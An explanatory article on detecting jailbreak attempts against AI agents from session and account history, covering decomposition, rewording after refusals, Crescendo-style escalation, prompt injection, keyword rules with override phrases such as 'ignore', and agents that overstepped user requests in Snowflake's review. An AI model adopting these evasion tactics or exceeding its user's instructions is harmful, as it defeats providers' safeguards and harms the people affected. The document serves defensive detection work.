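# Detecting jailbreak attempts against AI agents from user behaviour and session history

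## What counts as a jailbreak attempt, and what a detector can see

Jailbreak detection means recognising when a user is trying to make an AI model do what its safety rules forbid. Providers, the companies that offer these models over the internet, train them to refuse certain requests, such as writing malware. They also run classifiers, separate programs that label requests and answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Much of this screening looks at one request or one conversation at a time. It can miss attempts in which every message looks ordinary and the purpose shows only in the order of the messages or in the user's conduct over days. Behaviour-based detection examines this longer record of the user's activity.

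In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent for a program that collects saved passwords from other people's computers. The agent refuses. The user asks three more times, saying first that the program is for a class, then that an employer has approved it, then that it is only a demonstration, and the agent refuses each time. The user then stops mentioning passwords and asks, one at a time, for three routines of a kind that programmers request every day: one that searches a disk for files of a certain type, one that reads a database, and one that uploads a file to a server. The agent writes all three and runs them to check that they work.

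An *agent* is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. The definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes two properties that matter for detection: an agent keeps state from one exchange to the next, and it changes its surroundings. Each message from the user or the model is a *turn*. A *session* is one continuous conversation or agent run with a shared context, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results. In the invented case, the trajectory would contain seven requests, four refusals, the code of three routines and the output of the test runs. The *account history* is the record of earlier sessions that the provider can tie to one account, and it would include any similar attempt the same user had made last week.

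### Attempts, successes and look-alikes

A *jailbreak attempt* is a user's effort to make a model do what its safety rules forbid, whether or not it succeeds. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, similarly defines jailbreak attempts as deliberate efforts by users to bypass safety guardrails. This excludes third parties and users who trigger a safeguard by accident. The blunt first request in the invented case is borderline because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "jailbreak" only for unusual ways of prompting that get around safeguards. The three rewordings count as attempts under Anthropic's definition too.

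Those rewordings all failed. The last three requests amount to a success only if the user can assemble the pieces into the forbidden program. Even a successful jailbreak may do no harm. Kumari, in the Business Standard article *Explained* (November 2026), notes that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data; that depends on what the model can do and what it can access. Failed attempts are still useful to a defender because they reveal what the user wants before the user gets it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that logs of user activity let a provider respond to attempted attacks as well as successful ones. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated efforts to get past a refusal among the threats to monitor.

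In *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the agent reads. People often use the term when they mean jailbreaking, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained, but the two are different problems. Suppose the coding agent opens a downloaded project whose documentation hides an instruction to upload the user's private keys. If the agent complied, the trajectory would show a forbidden action, but the user would be the victim. In NIST's taxonomy, a jailbreak comes from the primary user, while an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and in many cases harms the primary user. Confusingly, the taxonomy also uses "direct prompt injection" for instructions that the user supplies. A provider that looked only at the agent's actions could close the victim's account, so the record has to show where each instruction came from.

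Plain misuse may meet no refusal. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. As reported, these questions did not ask how to build a bomb, and a user need not talk a model out of its rules to ask them. The paper treats the episode as an example of *decomposition*, which means splitting a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. The last three requests in the invented case have the same form, but they follow four refusals, and a reader can infer from those refusals what the requests are probably for.

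Honest users also reword refused requests. Stronger safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests, which Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for misuse safeguards, calls over-refusals. Some of these refusals are intentional. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 keep a "safety margin". They let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and the company knowingly blocks many benign requests this way. The margin is larger than for earlier models, and even routine work such as debugging or log analysis can be blocked by mistake.

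A programmer whose debugging request is refused will naturally explain its purpose and ask again. In a transcript, this looks much like the second and third requests in the invented case. For high-risk security work, Anthropic holds that legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anyone can make claims about both, but a conversation seldom proves either.

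### From one turn to a campaign

A detector can judge a turn, a session, an account, or a campaign across several accounts. Judging a single turn takes the least data and can be done before the model replies. It works for requests whose wording alone shows they are forbidden, such as the first one in the invented case. But the request for an upload routine would read the same if it came from a web developer.

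The session also shows the order of events, including what the agent refused, what the user did next, and where the requests are heading. Direction matters most for gradual escalation, in which a user starts with ordinary questions and moves in small steps towards something the model would have refused at the outset. Microsoft researchers described one such attack, Crescendo, in 2024. Brown and colleagues later tried it on fifty difficult biosecurity questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. It raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 1% to 13% for GPT-5, both since superseded, so it was less effective against the newer model but still a risk. To detect gradual escalation, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each turn for safety and treating a sudden or sustained fall in the scores as a warning.

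*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) measured how much session history helps a detector. It ran a fixed set of multi-turn conversations through one detector twice, first showing it each user turn alone and then all the user's turns so far. An alarm on any turn counted as an alarm on the whole conversation. With single turns, the detector wrongly flagged 51% of the innocent conversations and missed 6% of the attacks. With the history, it wrongly flagged 22% and missed 4%. The history mainly reduced false alarms, because innocent messages that looked odd alone made sense once the detector had the earlier ones. A service that flagged 22% of its innocent conversations would still be close to unusable, and because the conversations were fixed in advance, no attacker was adapting to the detector.

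Account history lets a detector connect a user's behaviour across sessions. If a user gives up on Monday and opens a new session on Tuesday, a session-level detector has no record of Monday's attempt. Brown and colleagues assume a defender who can follow each user under a stable identifier, keep a buffer of past requests and responses, and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This assumption fails if the user opens another account or the provider has no history to consult, for example under *zero data retention*, where the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing.

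The evidence of a campaign lies in what several accounts have in common. Brown and colleagues describe an example from a 2025 threat report, in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities used language models at each step of recruitment. Requests for a cover letter or help with an interview question are harmless on their own, so the provider had to reason over many users' sequences of requests to recognise the scheme. That requires *linkage*, the provider's ability to tell that several requests come from the same person or, in a case like this, from people working together.

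There is less research on threats that unfold over longer periods. Chu reviewed 116 papers on AI agent security, grouped the threats by whether they unfold within one model call, within one session or across sessions, and found no benchmark that tested cross-session threats. This finding applies only to attacks that persist through an agent's stored memory. The survey excludes human misuse such as malware writing, which is the problem Brown and colleagues built their benchmark to study.

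### Stateless and stateful detectors

A *stateless* detector judges each request alone, while a *stateful* detector also takes earlier requests into account. The same model can work either way, as the single detector in the replay experiment did.

The distinction entered machine-learning security through *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which studied image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly, submits it, looks at the label that comes back, and repeats until the classifier gets the picture wrong. The series of near-copies looks suspicious even if no single picture does. Chen and colleagues stored each account's recent queries and converted every picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures had similar numbers. They flagged a new query if its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the store was too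 small. They proposed cancelling the account at that point and measuring the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker had to open. Later designs, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes them, have much the same parts: a measure of similarity, a store of past queries, a cut-off, and a response such as rejecting the query or banning the account.

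Similarity alone is less useful for language models. In the invented case, it would probably connect the four similar versions of the password request, but it would miss the three routines, which have little in common except their use. Work on stateful defences focused mostly on images for years, and Brown and colleagues present their benchmark as the first of such defences for individual users of language models. A stateful detector for language models has to work out what dissimilar requests would amount to if someone combined them.

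### Two ideas from intrusion detection

Checking a user's history for signs of attack is much older than language models. Intrusion detection software has long used two methods, matching activity against known attack patterns and looking for departures from normal behaviour. The primary source for the second method is a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. It keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares new log entries with it, updates it as habits change, and reports whatever does not fit.

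Zhang and colleagues apply both methods to applications built on language models. To catch known patterns, they would check prompts for suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore previous rules. To catch anomalies, they would turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far it is from the embeddings of ordinary requests. Pattern matching misses any attack that nobody has recorded yet. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but it requires normal behaviour to be fairly narrow.

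Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, found that short sequences of the requests programs make to the operating system separated normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs. A mail server makes the same few kinds of request all day, but a person with a coding agent may write a tax spreadsheet in the morning and a network scanner in the afternoon, and a new job can make a profile of their behaviour from last month useless. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, spends a normal working day making requests that would be alarming from almost anyone else.

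Repetitive use can cause false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a series of stills from a security camera may set off a similarity-based detector, because the frames, like the queries in an attack, are near-copies of one another. Harmful requests can also look normal. When Brown and colleagues mapped prompts by their internal representation in the language model Llama-3-8B, the jailbreak prompts fell near questions that models refuse, while the fragments of decomposed tasks fell mostly among benign prompts. A detector that looks for outliers would be unlikely to flag those fragments.

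### Terms for a detector's errors

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of real attacks it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases it flags. Either figure alone can mislead. In the replay experiment in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, a comparison classifier had a perfect detection rate because it flagged every conversation, including the innocent ones.

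*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, and it matters most to a person reviewing a queue of alerts. It depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are attacks. In the replay experiment, the classifier that flagged every conversation was right 63% of the time, so about 63% of the conversations were attacks. Live traffic is mostly innocent, so the same detector has far lower precision there.

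A *threshold* is the score at which a detector triggers a response, such as a refusal, a ban, or a *fallback*, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold to keep false alarms at a rate they considered tolerable. If someone submitted the whole training set of ordinary images in random order, 0.1% of them would raise an alarm. They added that a real service might need a lower rate. Anthropic instead used a wide safety margin on Fable 5, accepting more blocked innocent requests to be more confident that harmful ones would not get through.

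## Behavioural signals in requests and in the agent's actions

A detector that works from behaviour combines *behavioural signals* into a score and compares that score with a threshold. A behavioural signal measures what a user or an agent does over time, such as how closely a request resembles an earlier one, or which tools the agent used just before. It differs from the content of any one message. In the invented case, the fourth request for the password program has nearly the same content as the first, but it comes after three refusals, and only a record of the session shows that.

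For each of fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models, Zhang and colleagues name the monitoring artefacts an operator should log and the patterns to look for. Their position paper proposes these measurements without testing them. Some of the signals are meant for other threats, such as copying a model by collecting its answers, and may not work well for detecting jailbreak attempts.

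### Repeated requests and weakening refusals

Zhang and colleagues' first suggestion for detecting misuse is to watch for near-duplicates of requests the model has refused. The crudest measure of similarity is Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one message into another. It catches requests in which the user has changed only a word or two, but misses thorough rewordings.

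*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a filter, placed between users and a model, that compares words instead. The filter cuts each message into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs two messages share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two messages with 30 runs each, 24 of them shared, have 36 distinct runs, so their similarity is 24/36, or 0.67. The signal fires when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages score above 0.5. The four password requests in the invented case would make three pairs. The filter skips messages shorter than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), because short conversational replies would cause false alarms. It does not check whether the model refused anything, so someone who pastes the same long instruction above a series of short customer letters could also trigger the signal.

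Embeddings can connect requests that share a meaning but few words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. The result is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

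Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used 1,024-dimensional embeddings to find near-identical prompts in the logs of 15 chat models, with similarity cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95 for different purposes. In some cases, the same model had refused a prompt in one conversation and answered an exact duplicate in another, because models pick their words partly at random. A user who notices this has a reason to resend a refused request unchanged. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, users seemed slightly more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev traced this pattern to persistent users retrying, but the logs do not show how many of these users meant harm.

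Refusals that soften from one turn to the next may also be a sign that the user is gradually overcoming the model's resistance. *ADVERSA* (2026) measured this in 15 attack conversations of up to ten rounds, with three judges scoring each reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. In three of those, the model complied fully in the first round, so there was no refusal to weaken. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused outright, then gave detailed help as soon as the attacker recast the request as a security exercise. None of the four showed a gradual decline that could have served as a warning, though 15 conversations are too few to estimate a rate. Softening can also be the right response, such as when a programmer explains a debugging request that the model had misread.

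Counting refusals requires knowing what the model refused and why, because a user who argues with a model that says it is unable to do something is not attempting a jailbreak. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched 450 selected conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, for phrases such as "I cannot" and found them in 138 (31%). The phrases concerned things the models were unable to do, such as producing anything other than text.

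Training data can also obscure the signal. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) includes 4,657 examples of persistence after refusal among its 98,626 training conversations, but it labels a conversation as a jailbreak only if the model produced harmful content at some point. A user who asked ten times and failed each time would count as safe, so a detector trained on these labels learns to recognise successful jailbreaks and may miss the failed attempts that could have given an early warning.

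### Abrupt changes and gradual drift

Zhang and colleagues propose labelling each request in a session by intent and flagging rapid shifts, for example from ordinary questions to running code or reading sensitive data. In the invented case, the shift that reveals the attempt goes the other way, from requesting a forbidden program to requesting three harmless routines. A detector that reacts only to rising risk would miss it.

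Honest users change direction after a refusal too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recover after refusing a harmless request, includes an instruction for its simulated users to move to a related subject without repeating the refused question, for instance from persuasion techniques to the analysis of rhetoric. These users are scripted, so the benchmark does not show how often real people do this. Many abrupt changes in agent sessions also happen because the user has finished one job and started another.

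Gradual drift has no single jump to flag. *Peak + Accumulation* gives each turn a risk score and checks whether the scores have risen without a break over at least the last three turns, so it misses an uneven rise. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is less rigid. It turns each user message into an embedding tuned to bring out signs of attack, then feeds the embeddings in order to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary and revises it at every step, so early messages can affect its assessment of later ones.

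The test set held 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 innocent conversations. The network reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two existing detectors without such a memory. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the innocent conversations a median of four, so part of the network's advantage may come from length alone.

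*PsychoPass* (2026) treats a conversation as a path and measures the path's shape separately for the user's turns, the model's turns and the two together. All 7,525 conversations it studied were attacks generated with Crescendo, an escalation method from 2024, and the classifiers predicted which would succeed. The experiments therefore do not show whether an attacker's path differs from that of a chemistry student, who also moves from general questions to specific ones while learning.

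### Sensitive details, speed and timing

Some conversations become worrying as requests accumulate. Many people would have had innocent reasons to ask any one of the questions reported from the Las Vegas case, about explosive targets, ammunition and fireworks law. A detector can track the accumulation by tagging each request with the sensitive subjects it touches and counting the different tags in a session. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method for company documents, in which the operator logs each user's queries and the documents the system returned, then looks for queries that are unusually broad or lean towards confidential material. Legitimate work, such as an audit or a lawyer gathering papers for a lawsuit, would produce the same log.

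Request rate and timing can be measured without interpreting the text. The patterns Zhang and colleagues list include sudden bursts, submissions at fixed intervals, and volumes that repeatedly approach a usage limit without crossing it. They propose fixed intervals as a sign of scripted feedback, and near-limit use as a sign of someone slowly extracting a model's training data. Ordinary automation also produces all of these patterns. For example, a nightly job runs at fixed intervals, and a business that has paid for a certain volume has good reason to use most of it.

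Timing is harder to interpret in agent sessions, because one user message can set off dozens of actions within seconds. A fast run of tool calls may only mean that the agent is working through a long task. Timing is more informative about the user if the detector measures only the gaps between the user's own messages.

### Unusual sequences of tool calls

An agent's tool calls record what it tried to do, whatever reason the user gave. The simplest signals come from individual calls or the number of calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking how many calls each user message produces. They also suggest flagging arguments far outside the usual range, such as a very large transfer from a function that normally sends less than $1,000, and flagging users with few privileges who get the agent to use a tool reserved for people with more. A company's annual bonus payment could trigger the argument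 check, and an administrative assistant doing a manager's paperwork could trigger the privilege check.

The order of calls can reveal more. Yu, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, adapt methods that payment companies use against fraud. Their detector computes, among other things:

- the running total of risk from the tools used so far, and whether the risk has only risen;
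- the share of the last three turns in which the agent called a high-risk tool;
- whether an email recipient or file path is absent from a profile of innocent use, much as a bank notices a login from a new device;
- the number of turns between the first reading of a sensitive file and a later message to someone outside.

For that last signal, suppose an agent opens a payroll file at turn 3 and sends an email to an outside address at turn 5. Neither step is necessarily alarming, but because they are only two turns apart, the email may contain the payroll data. Even that could be legitimate, for example if the recipient is the company's accountant.

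In tests by Yu and colleagues, these cross-turn signals alone did almost as well as the full detector, which also used the wording of prompts, counts of retries and refused actions, and the presence of untrusted material. This result should be discounted heavily because the sessions were simulated from templates and the signals closely matched the attacks in them. The four attack types included reading a sensitive file and then sending an external email, moving steadily to riskier tools, and making a burst of sensitive reads. Yu and colleagues also count prompt injection as an attack, so an alarm from their detector does not show whether the user is the attacker or the victim.

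### A keyword rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Counting suspicious phrases is about the simplest way to look for jailbreak attempts in a session. Splunk, which makes software for searching logs, publishes a rule of this kind for Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. According to Splunk's *Detection: M365 Copilot Agentic Jailbreak Attack*, the rule counts the distinct jailbreak indicators in each user session. Someone who tried several kinds of manipulation would therefore score higher than someone who used one odd phrase.

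The published search only checks each prompt against five patterns, such as "always" or "automatic" followed later by "respond", and lists every prompt that matches at least one. It shows the user's name next to each match, but it is stateless and does not count indicators or group prompts by session, so an analyst would have to do the counting. Splunk marks the rule as experimental, disables it by default and lists its automated tests as failing.

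Ordinary office language can match Splunk's detection rules. One rule's patterns include "every" or "all" followed by "prompt", so its results would include a request to ask all suppliers for a prompt reply. A companion rule, *Detection: M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts*, flags any prompt that contains "ignore", including an instruction to ignore the second attachment. Splunk warns that security testers and people who study or teach AI safety can trigger false alarms with both rules.

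The agentic rule would also miss most of the behaviour this kind of detection is meant to catch. It searches only the text of prompts and ignores refusals and tool calls. A user who avoids the listed phrases or writes in another language is likely to get past it, and the three routines in the invented case contain nothing it would match. The rule can help someone investigate a session afterwards but cannot interrupt one, because an administrator has to export the text of prompts with eDiscovery, a tool for legal and compliance investigations, before searching it. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft's general audit log leaves out this text to protect privacy.

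### Snowflake's trajectory detector

Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage and analysis, built a detector that assesses what an agent did over a whole session. The detector works from the session's trace, a log of messages, tool calls, results, timestamps and other metadata. It first normalises the trace by rewriting events from different products in a common format. It also replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data before any model reads the trace. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the detector stops processing that session.

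The detector has to split long sessions. It cuts only between events and overlaps neighbouring pieces, so related steps on either side of a cut can still appear together. Each event keeps its identifier, so a reviewer can trace a finding back to the original log entry.

Snowflake describes judging trajectories in two stages. A small, cheap model screens every trajectory and drops those it classifies as harmless. A stronger reasoning model then examines the rest with additional context, such as the person's role in the organisation and their permissions. Each stage returns a decision, the evidence for it, a short rationale and a confidence score. The detector then merges the findings from all the pieces into one result for the session. An empty or malformed answer counts as a failure that someone must resolve, because treating it as "no problem found" would let sessions through unexamined.

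Snowflake checked the results by reviewing 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in a fixed set of internal data. Reviewers read the original requests, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcomes.

| Outcome of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

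Precision in this set was therefore at least 3.4%, and it would be 8.0% if every candidate and unresolved case were real. Even at the higher figure, a reviewer would open about a dozen sessions to find one real case. Some of the 21 confirmed cases were users directing an agent towards misuse, but in others the agent went beyond what the user had asked, which is not a jailbreak attempt. Snowflake does not present the figures as the detector's accuracy in production, since the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The detection rate is unknown because a review of flagged sessions cannot find the attacks that the detector missed.

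### Why the same actions can be an attack or a job

In most of the 561 authorised sessions, the agent took technical steps that looked risky. Snowflake mentions defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and system log analysis. An administrator checking which files an account can open may run the same commands as an intruder who has stolen that account. The model's confidence did not separate authorised from unauthorised work well. Reviewers had to establish who had set the objective, whether the work stayed within what that person was allowed to do, and whether it had any real effect.

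In a separate three-week trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from employees whose job was to attack the company's own systems. The detector found potentially risky activity by every employee, but raised no alerts once it accounted for what their tests were authorised to cover. That is the right result if they all stayed within those limits. But the trial included no tester known to have exceeded them, so it doesn't show whether the detector would have caught one who did.

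The detector examined about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff and flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were writing software in a way that resembled mapping a network. Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36, which a small team could review.

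The number of attack techniques in a user's record is also a poor guide to risk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and counted the techniques it had used from a standard catalogue of attacks. The two were only weakly correlated (0.27). The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 got the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because it had built a system in which the agent chained the stages of an attack together and chose its next steps without waiting for a person.

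That finding favours signals based on the sequence of actions over simple counts. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing detection for autonomous, multi-step activity. But all 832 accounts were malicious, so the study cannot show how often legitimate testers, who also automate their work, would look the same. Snowflake could consult its own records of roles and permissions, but a company that sells a model to the public usually knows far less about its customers. Anthropic now uses a verification programme for higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, so that defenders can keep using its models.

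## Adding up evidence over a session

A detector that watches a live session has to decide after each turn whether the evidence so far justifies an alarm. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* states the problem in a form that fits most session-level detectors. A session is a sequence of turns, and its first t turns are a *prefix*. The detector gives each prefix a score, p_t, which estimates the probability that the session is a jailbreak. It raises an alarm at the first turn where the score reaches the threshold, τ:

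alarm turn = the smallest t for which p_t ≥ τ

The detector raises an alarm only if a prefix reaches the threshold. In the invented case, it would score the session after the first password request, then after the first two requests, and so on up to all seven. An alarm at the seventh request could still stop the upload routine, but the agent would already have written the other two routines. Later innocent turns cannot cancel an alarm, so every extra turn adds another chance of a false alarm.

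Some detectors use one model to read the whole session so far. Others score each turn separately and combine the scores with a fixed rule. Fixed rules take little compute, and anyone can work out by hand which sessions they will get wrong.

### Four rules for combining turn scores

The simplest rule scores a session by its highest turn score so far. It works well when one request is blatant, even if that request comes late in an otherwise ordinary session. But it misses persistent, mildly suspicious behaviour. With a threshold of 0.7, a user whose every turn scores 0.5 never triggers an alarm.

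Averaging the turn scores does not fix this. *Peak + Accumulation* proves that if every turn has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however long the session lasts. An average also can't exceed the highest score, so at the same threshold it misses every attack that the highest-score rule misses, and others too. For example, if nineteen turns score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.14. The advantage of averaging is that one odd message in a long innocent session rarely causes an alarm.

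A *decaying sum* lets mild evidence build up while older evidence fades. After each turn, the detector multiplies its running total by a number below 1 and adds the new score. With a multiplier of 0.8 and a score of 0.5 on every turn, the total goes 0.5, 0.9, 1.22, 1.48, so it would pass an alarm level of 1.4 on the fourth turn. But a single blatant turn with the maximum score of 1 would not reach that level on its own. And if the user in the invented case had done ten ordinary jobs between the refusals and the three routines, only 11% of the total from the refusals would remain.

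*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents, uses a rescaled version of this rule called an exponential moving average, which updates the value by taking a weighted average of the old value and the new score, with fixed weights. It pairs this with a plain average of the most recent scores, which responds better to a brief rise. It also scores actions separately for immediate harm, so that detecting a single dangerous action doesn't depend on evidence building up.

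The fourth rule, *running log-odds*, adds up how strongly each turn points towards or away from an attack. Unlike the other three, it produces a number that can be read as a probability if its inputs are right.

### From odds of 1 to 1,000 to even odds

Suppose there is one attack for every 1,000 innocent sessions, so the odds that a session is an attack start at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a certain kind of suspicious turn is four times as likely in an attack as in an innocent session. By Bayes' rule, each such turn multiplies the odds by four.

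| Suspicious turns so far | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 to 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 to 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 to 1,000 | 6.0% |
| 4 | 256 to 1,000 | 20.4% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 50.6% |

After three suspicious turns, the session is still almost certainly innocent, because attacks are rare. Five suspicious turns multiply the odds of an attack by 1,024, which brings them to about even. A sixth raises the probability to 80%.

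Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, the session's score starts at about −10, each suspicious turn adds 2, and a total of 0 means even odds. A turn that is half as likely in an attack as in an innocent session subtracts 1.

Because ordinary turns subtract, this rule goes wrong on a session that starts with a lot of honest work. Twenty turns that each subtract 1 would take the total from −10 to −30, and it would then take fifteen suspicious turns to reach even odds. The usual remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 as a method for continuous inspection. It adds up evidence in the same way but never lets the total fall below zero:

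new total = max(0, old total + evidence from this turn)

CUSUM is designed to detect a change partway through a session, so it suits cases where a user works normally all morning and starts an attack in the afternoon. However, it discards real evidence that a user is innocent.

### Why reworded requests count for less

The table multiplies by four every time, which is correct only if each turn is fresh evidence. In general, the right multiplier depends on the turns that came before:

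multiplier = P(this turn | earlier turns, attack) / P(this turn | earlier turns, innocent)

Here P( ) means probability, and the bar means "given". The four password requests and a fifth rewording would look like five suspicious turns, but many honest users also reword a request after a model refuses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of attackers and 40% of honest users do so after each refusal. Each rewording is then only 1.5 times likelier in an attack. The first request multiplies the odds by 4 and the four rewordings multiply them by 1.5 each, which raises them from 1 to 1,000 to about 20 to 1,000. That is a probability of 2%, compared with 51% from the simple sum. If a faulty program resends the same request automatically, the repeats add no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1,000.

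A detector can reduce the overcount by grouping near-copies of a request, counting the first in full and giving the rest a smaller multiplier. To set that multiplier well, a provider needs to know how often honest users reword refused requests.

Repetition can still be dangerous, because every retry gives the model another chance to comply. *Peak + Accumulation* cites earlier research in which multi-turn jailbreaks worked much like repeated tries at a single-turn attack. Its signal for near-identical messages therefore adds 0.7 to a session's score. That equals the blocking threshold, so repetition alone is enough to block a session, whatever the messages are about. Slowing down retries may be justified, but a score built this way should not be read as the probability that the user is an attacker.

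### Running totals in two detectors

The full rule in *Peak + Accumulation* starts with the highest turn score and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern. It also adds 0.15 for each additional category of pattern, and separate bonuses for rising scores and repetition. A session of four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category gets 0.95 and is blocked, whereas an average would give 0.5. A session with one turn that scores 0.3 and three clean turns gets 0.41 and passes.

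In the test, the rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 innocent conversations. Nearly all the innocent conversations were real ChatGPT chats, but nearly all the attacks were artificial, assembled from sentences in a collection of jailbreak prompts. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4 lifted the detection rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, because it moved a whole group of nearly identical attacks from a score of 0.675 to exactly 0.7. Real attacks would probably be more varied. On two other datasets, where the attackers used innocuous language, the rule caught nothing. It scores each turn by matching phrases, so no way of adding up the scores can detect an attack that avoids those phrases.

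*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to richer turn scores. At each turn, its detector computes a risk score from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model. It converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for innocent conversations, and adds the result to a total that cannot go below zero. When the total nears the alarm level, a small network simulates eight possible continuations with messages taken from attacks and eight with innocent messages. If the two groups diverge enough, the detector raises the alarm early.

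Yan and colleagues measure *detection lead*, the number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful answer. A negative lead means that the alarm came too late. Their main test used about 30,000 synthetic attacks and innocent conversations on matching topics:

| Version | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CUSUM | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
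| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |

Waiting for evidence to build up cut false alarms by more than 40%, but delayed alarms and let more attacks through. The five separate safety classifiers in the comparison judged each turn alone, and each had a negative lead on average.

Real traffic would probably cause more false alarms than the test did, because GPT-4o wrote the innocent conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any that a safety classifier flagged. At each turn, the detector scores the whole conversation so far and adds that score to the total, so it counts early evidence several times. CUSUM's classic guarantee of the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms does not apply here, because it assumes independent observations.

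### Conversational Risk Accumulation

Some evidence lies in the relation between turns and does not appear in any turn score. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for sessions in which every turn looks low-risk but the session as a whole breaks a policy. Their framework keeps three state variables and updates them after each exchange:

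- **Drift** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the user's stated aim at the start and a summary of the conversation now.
- **Accumulated disclosure** measures how much the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Restricted facts count seven times as much as public ones, and a nearly complete profile counts far more than a few scattered facts.
- **Weakening refusals** is the downward slope of the model's refusals over a window of six turns.

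The simplest version rescales the three variables and adds them with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The refusal variable responds slowly because it needs a full window of turns after the decline begins, which leaves little time to act in an eight-turn session.

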